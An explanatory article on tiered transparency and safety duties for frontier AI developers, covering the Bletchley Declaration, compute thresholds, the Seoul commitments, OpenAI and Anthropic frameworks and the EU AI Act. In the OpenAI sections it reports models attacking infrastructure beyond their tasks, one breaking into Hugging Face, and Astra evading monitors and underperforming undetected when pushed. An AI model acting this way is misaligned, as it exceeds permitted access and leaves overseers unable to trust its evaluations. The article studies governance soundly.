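# Tiered transparency duties for developers of frontier AI models

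## What the Bletchley signatories endorsed, and what tiering means

Tiered transparency duties require the developers of the most capable AI models to disclose, test and report more than other developers. A legislature sets a threshold for something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model or the developer's yearly revenue, and places heavier duties on developers above it. Models above the threshold are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that are at or near the most capable of their time. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which differ in whom they cover, what developers must publish and whether anyone checks compliance.

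Governments first agreed on the general direction at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published their joint statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is short and mostly general, and later laws fill in what it left open.

### The Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). They included the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. AI companies attended the summit, but the Declaration is a statement by governments alone.

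The signatories affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and they name safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They also "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. In a separate passage on their own agenda, the governments say they will work on a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". Alongside those policies they list more transparency from private developers of frontier AI, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government.

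The signatory governments affirm a responsibility, encourage transparency and say their agenda "will focus on" certain policies, but they do not promise to pass any laws. Each country is to build its own "respective" policies, and the signatories add that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They come closest to tiering in a sentence about proportionate regulation, which they say "could include" classifying risks "where appropriate". Each country can therefore choose whether to sort models or developers into classes.

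The signatories chose no measure of capability, set no threshold, and created no regulator, penalty or deadline. They also did not settle whether developers should be transparent towards the public or towards governments. Their definition of the frontier is open to dispute too. It covers general-purpose models, and some narrow systems, that match or exceed the capabilities "present in today's most advanced models". A great many models now qualify if "today" means November 2023, whereas only a handful qualify at any time if it means the current date. The second reading is surely the intended one, but a law needs a test that a company can apply to its own model before training it.

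Participants discussed going further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several expected voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Some also suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, perhaps only once the model reaches certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before release. The participants left both ideas for later summits. A roundtable under Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said more bluntly that company policies were "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards and regulation, according to the UK government's summaries of the first day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

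Lawyers class a text like this as soft law, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does with the whole summit series. K4DD, a British research programme on international development, points out in *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) that non-binding agreements are quicker to adopt and draw more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. Fewer countries would probably have signed the Declaration if it had set a numerical threshold, and perhaps the United States or China would have stayed out. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) also credit the early summits with pushing companies to act and giving the drafters of the EU's code of practice something to build on, though their memo drew on a workshop with the summits' organisers.

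Wide endorsement has not produced uniform law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most frontier models are built, so it shows how far the idea has spread but not how the main developers fare under it. On the day of the Declaration, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, welcomed the call for transparency in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He had already asked then that the next summit settle which standards must be international and which can be left to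 each country.

### The British paper on safety processes

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK government published five days before the summit, states much more directly that duties should scale with capability. It says that policies "must be proportionate and based on capabilities", since capabilities are "the key driver of risk". The government addressed the paper to "a very small number of AI organisations" at the cutting edge and did not expect companies working at lower risk to consider the same range of measures. This is already a two-tier scheme, although the government gave no test for deciding who belongs in which tier.

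Within the upper tier, the government described further levels of precaution, which it called responsible capability scaling. A developer assesses a model's risks before building it and before releasing it. It also sets thresholds in advance for dangerous capabilities, such as a marked increase in the risk of cyberattacks. It defines each threshold by observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether the model has crossed it. The developer commits to particular safeguards for each threshold. If a model reaches a threshold before those safeguards are in place, the developer should be ready to pause training or restrict access until they are. The government also advised setting some thresholds low as a buffer, and it conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk.

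None of this was binding. The government presented the paper as a menu of nine processes and wrote that nobody should read it as "government policy that must be enacted". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that voluntary guidance like this can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for organisations that ignore it. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published safety policies by the time of the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the policies a good step but found them short on key detail.

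### The parts of a tiered scheme

To turn the principle into a rule, a government has to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, what developers in each tier must do, and who checks compliance.

The measure can be a property of the model, such as its training compute or its score on a test of hacking ability, or a property of the developer, such as revenue. Each kind of measure leads to different mistakes. A revenue test exempts a small company with a dangerous model, while a compute test treats a university and a trillion-dollar company alike if they train models with the same amount of compute.

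The threshold is the value of that measure at which a duty begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the trade-off in setting it: raising the threshold exempts more harmless models but also misses more risky ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds, and treats compute thresholds as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. On that view, a large number of operations is a poor reason to forbid a model.

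The duties come in two kinds that are easily confused. A transparency duty requires a developer to disclose something, while an evaluation duty requires it to test the model for dangerous capabilities or let others do so. A developer could meet only the first by publishing an honest statement that it ran very few tests, or only the second by testing thoroughly and keeping the results private. The Bletchley signatories mentioned both duties within two sentences but did not say how they should fit together.

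Disclosure also divides by audience. Regulators sometimes need information that should not be made public. The UK government's paper gives the example of a test for dangerous capabilities, where a summary of the results may be fit to publish but the technique for eliciting the capability could help an attacker. The other reason for withholding information is to protect trade secrets. The paper sorts recipients roughly as follows.

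| Recipient | What the developer would share |
| --- | --- |
| Government authorities | Full information: plans and maximum compute before training, test results during it, risk assessments at release, incidents and near misses |
| The public | A transparency report with the model's purpose and limits and summaries of risk assessments and test results; incidents in outline |
| Independent evaluators | Much of what governments receive, case by case, plus access to the model, where possible without its safeguards |
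| Other AI developers | Lessons about risk assessment and some details of incidents; little about particular models |
| Downstream users | Information for managing risk in their own use, such as which uses break the developer's terms |

If a law requires only the second row, journalists and researchers get information they can use, but officials must rely on the developer's own summary. Requiring only the first row gives officials the detail, but outsiders can't judge whether officials are using it.

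Developers can check themselves, or be checked by a hired auditor, a state testing institute or a regulator with power to fine. A smaller group at Bletchley discussed who should do this. It included ten countries and the EU, without China, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Safety Testing* (2023), the session statement published by the UK government, gives developers responsibility for devising and running safety tests, and governments an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place. But a checker without powers is weak, and almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the authority to act on what it finds.

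### Training compute and the 6-times rule

Most of the laws use training compute as their first measure. Heim and Koessler define it as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers, by contrast, advertise speed, in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

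A developer can estimate the total before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on how to do it, in which the Commission gives this approximation for large language models of the standard "dense" design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words the model learns from, counted each time the model processes them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, explains in *Estimation* where the factor of 6 comes from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four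 more, for a total of about six.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes a model to be among the most capable, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It is about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, which comes from a federal executive order of October 2023. The model's developer would therefore be in the EU's upper tier but outside California's frontier category. With the same number of parameters, the model would have to be trained on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The first model in Epoch AI's records to reach that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and by extrapolation Epoch expected around 30 by the start of 2027.

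A second method, useful as a check on the first, multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical share for large training runs. At 40 percent, 10,000 H100s would need about 70 days to perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

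The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent either way in these estimates, and the example stays between the two thresholds across that range. Deciding what to count is harder. The Commission wants to include nearly everything that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later adjustments are frequent and other companies often make them.

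The model's design can matter more than either. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so Epoch AI counts only the active ones. If the 200-billion-parameter model in the example used 20 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

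## The Seoul commitments: companies set their own capability thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies agreed to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which governments had not defined at Bletchley six months earlier. Each company would decide which risks from its models it considered intolerable, publish its reasoning, and hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. California and other jurisdictions have since required the largest developers to publish their plans for doing this, but the companies still set the thresholds.

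### What the companies promised

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and had added more signatories by February 2025. The first sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text.

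The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They also promised to explain how they chose each threshold, give examples of situations that would cross it, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below it. They would continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguards would suffice, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

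The companies kept a lot of discretion. They may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by "other relevant risk factors". They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. One sentence limits this discretion by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

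The Seoul text is about the risk that remains after safeguards. In their frameworks, the leading companies have mostly turned this into capability thresholds like those the British government described before Bletchley. A company can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold without breaking its promise, if its safeguards work.

At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. But the companies set the thresholds now in use, and these differ from one company to the next.

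The promise to publish was the easiest to check. At least twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded each on 65 criteria. The grades were based on what the frameworks commit companies to do, so a company with strict written rules could score well even if it later broke them.

### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

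OpenAI wrote the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document on Californian and EU rules, confirmed in May 2026 that the older framework was still the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It looks only for risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

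OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

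In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide the ability it wants to measure. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts. The group does not have to follow the scores, since the framework allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The group then reviews a second report, on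 safeguards, and recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees this process.

OpenAI first rated a model Critical in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes further tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used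 two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The examples it published cover only a few pieces of software, so OpenAI had to judge that they amounted to "many" critical systems. A less cautious company could have decided from the same results that they did not.

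The benchmark scores are not for the default version of Astra but for the version that users would get through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive security work. They therefore indicate what the model can do, but not how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach.

### What the Critical rating led to

For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached that capability level. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

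OpenAI slowed down but did not halt completely. It paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Whether it complied with the rule depends on whether the rule began to apply on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, or on 1 September, when it confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. Because OpenAI decides when to confirm a rating, it also has some control over when a halt is due.

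The safeguards cover both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more firmly. The model refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI added monitors for unauthorised actions, which read the model's reasoning and can stop the model. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

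OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI does not say that Astra does this unprompted. Still, capability thresholds depend on tests that bring out a model's full ability, so this weakness matters most when a company reports that a model has not reached a threshold.

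### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research, including AI research. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. This threshold is harder to test than one for hacking because it partly concerns the speed of AI progress.

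For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. The rate must also be double what it would expect without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

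Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Progress at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

So the threshold is much higher than a doubling of researchers' productivity, which may not double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its staff. In July it excluded cases where AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is in tension with the Seoul requirement that others be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

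Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts assess whether its models have crossed the threshold and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

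Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to respond with unconventional security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, including making a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

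Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither commitment applies if a competitor with a comparable model lacks such measures, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause.

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. In 2024 Anthropic was still committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model if its risks cannot be kept below the threshold. Anthropic could perhaps answer that competitors' behaviour is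 one of the "other relevant risk factors" companies may use to define their thresholds, but that reading would allow a company to change its threshold whenever a competitor ignored its own.

OpenAI has a narrower exception of the same kind. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

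### Who checks the companies' judgment

Both companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Deciding that it has can delay a very valuable product. Toh and Jain say this arrangement is fast but lacks independent verification, and they propose that an independent body certify the results. Anthropic largely agrees. It writes that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

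*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is largely right about the framework's text, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice and the examples of safeguards are not a binding checklist. But OpenAI delayed Astra and added safeguards a year later, so a framework can affect what a company does without guaranteeing it.

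Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In the case of Astra, OpenAI itself announced that its model had reached a threshold. Companies sometimes make such admissions, although a high rating is also publicity for a model's capabilities. Checking claims that a model is still safe is more important, and these claims have become harder to support. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

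The same difficulty arises with models that might pursue the wrong goals. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that the first arguments for their safety may rely heavily on what the models cannot yet do. Those arguments weaken as models improve, so Anthropic expects developers to need other evidence later, such as from monitoring how the models behave inside the company and testing whether they deceive people. It also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

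METR could say this because it had seen more than the public. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on the central finding.

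The policy gives these reviewers no power to make Anthropic act on their criticism. It also requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, so its judgment largely determines whether an outside review is required.

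## The EU AI Act: two tiers of duties for general-purpose models

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments are accountable mostly to themselves, but in the EU they also answer to a regulator. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act calls the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market "providers". All providers must supply some basic documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission supervises all providers through its AI Office.

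### How a model reaches each tier

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's summary. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, according to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a law firm's briefing. By the 6-times rule, a model of that size gets there after about 17 trillion training tokens:

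6 × 10^9 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The Commission had suggested a threshold of 10^22 in a working paper earlier that year, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the higher final threshold excludes many small models. The test is only indicative. The Commission would not count a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech as general-purpose, even though it generates text, because it does one narrow task. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

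The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute serves as evidence of these capabilities. According to the text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which is a hundred times the lower tier's figure.

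A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that the model will cross it. Since providers can estimate training compute in advance, the duty to notify will often arise before training ends.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, but the Commission can reject the argument. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider would in practice have to show that its model is clearly weaker than the leading ones, and the Commission has broad leeway in judging this because the standard changes with the technology. A provider whose model is far behind the frontier might well succeed, but one at the frontier has almost no chance.

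The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who commented on the Bletchley Declaration, now chairs that panel, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

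- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may also gauge by cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
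- the number of registered end-users

Designation is meant for models that are dangerous or very widely used despite modest training compute. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

### Fine-tuned and open models

According to the European Commission, a company that adapts another developer's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the earlier example of a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 23 days on the same 10,000 chips. Hardly any company except a large AI developer would use that much compute on an adaptation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. If it exceeds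 the threshold, its documentation need only cover what it changed.

The rule keeps many ordinary businesses outside the law. It also leaves out someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning, because it goes by the compute used in a modification, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the result is.

Providers of open-source models are partly exempt. If a provider publishes a model's parameters and architecture under a free and open licence, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for downstream companies. It must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. Making money from the model ends the exemption, and the Commission interprets this broadly. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a licence that is free for some users but requires payment for commercial use disqualifies the model. So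 does collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially.

The exemption does not apply to the upper tier, so a provider that publishes the parameters of a model with systemic risk must meet every duty. If the Commission ordered a recall, the provider would struggle to carry it out because copies would remain on other people's computers.

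### What providers owe, and who sees it

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation on design, training, testing and energy use | All providers, except of qualifying open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limits | All providers, except of qualifying open-source models | Companies that build the model into their own products |
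| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers | No automatic recipient; the AI Office can ask about it |
| A summary of the content used for training | All providers | The public |
| Notification that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Upper tier | The Commission |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing, and assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Upper tier | The AI Office, through the technical documentation |
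| Reports of serious incidents and corrective measures | Upper tier | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on | Upper tier | No automatic recipient; the AI Office can ask about it |

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, unless the open-source exemption applies.

Very little of this reaches the public. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, mainly to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. This is the only document that all providers must publish, and it contains nothing about dangerous capabilities. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier, so the public can find out which models have systemic risk, but not what the providers' tests found.

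The Act requires an upper-tier provider to evaluate its model and record the results. It does not itself require the provider to send those results to the AI Office before release, so even officials have to ask for much of the information.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. For example, developers must report incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, released on 10 July 2025, gives the specifics. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) applies only to the upper tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

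Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused in July 2025, PPC Land reported. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them. Signing is not a full defence. Only official European standards would create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

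Signatories write a safety framework, as many of them had already promised to do in Seoul. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they define levels, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which levels they would accept and why. Companies therefore still set their own thresholds, but the AI Office now receives the framework without the redactions a public version might have, and can question it.

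Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. Signatories therefore routinely give the AI Office much more information than they would under the Act alone. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report within 15 working days of release. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

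Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company can therefore comply with the Code while publishing little, if it can persuade the AI Office that publishing more was unnecessary.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside test for a particular risk if its model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip the test if it looked for evaluators early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the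 risk is acceptable.

The exception for equally safe models better fits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, since a new model more capable than any before it should rarely qualify. The exception for companies that search for an outside tester and fail to find one is more worrying. Few organisations can test for help with bioweapons or for loss of control, and a company has some influence over whether they accept, through the access, time and terms it offers.

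**Incident deadlines.** The time a signatory has for its first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out
- 10 days for a person's death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

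The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the clock. The law firm BCLP also lists the first two deadlines, and ALLAI lists the first. Providers must report a stolen model sooner than a death, which makes sense if the aim is to contain harm that may still be spreading.

The first report can contain little detail. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, signatories then update it every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. Signatories must also search news reports, research and databases for incidents, and give users and other outsiders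 a way to report them.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires each signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. Signatories must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. At OpenAI and Anthropic, where company leaders make the final decision on thresholds, this at least obliges the company to say who is supposed to challenge those leaders.

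### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, while providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

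The EU amended the Act in 2026, shortly before these powers took effect, but left the two tiers unchanged. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Holistic AI reports that the wording of Article 51 has not changed since the EU adopted it, and Wilson Sonsini found that the Omnibus did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models.

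The Commission prefers to begin with informal discussions with providers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers where the discussions fall short. The AI Office soon used those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their upper-tier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the regulator, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

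More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models and others were about copyright, particularly for companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary.

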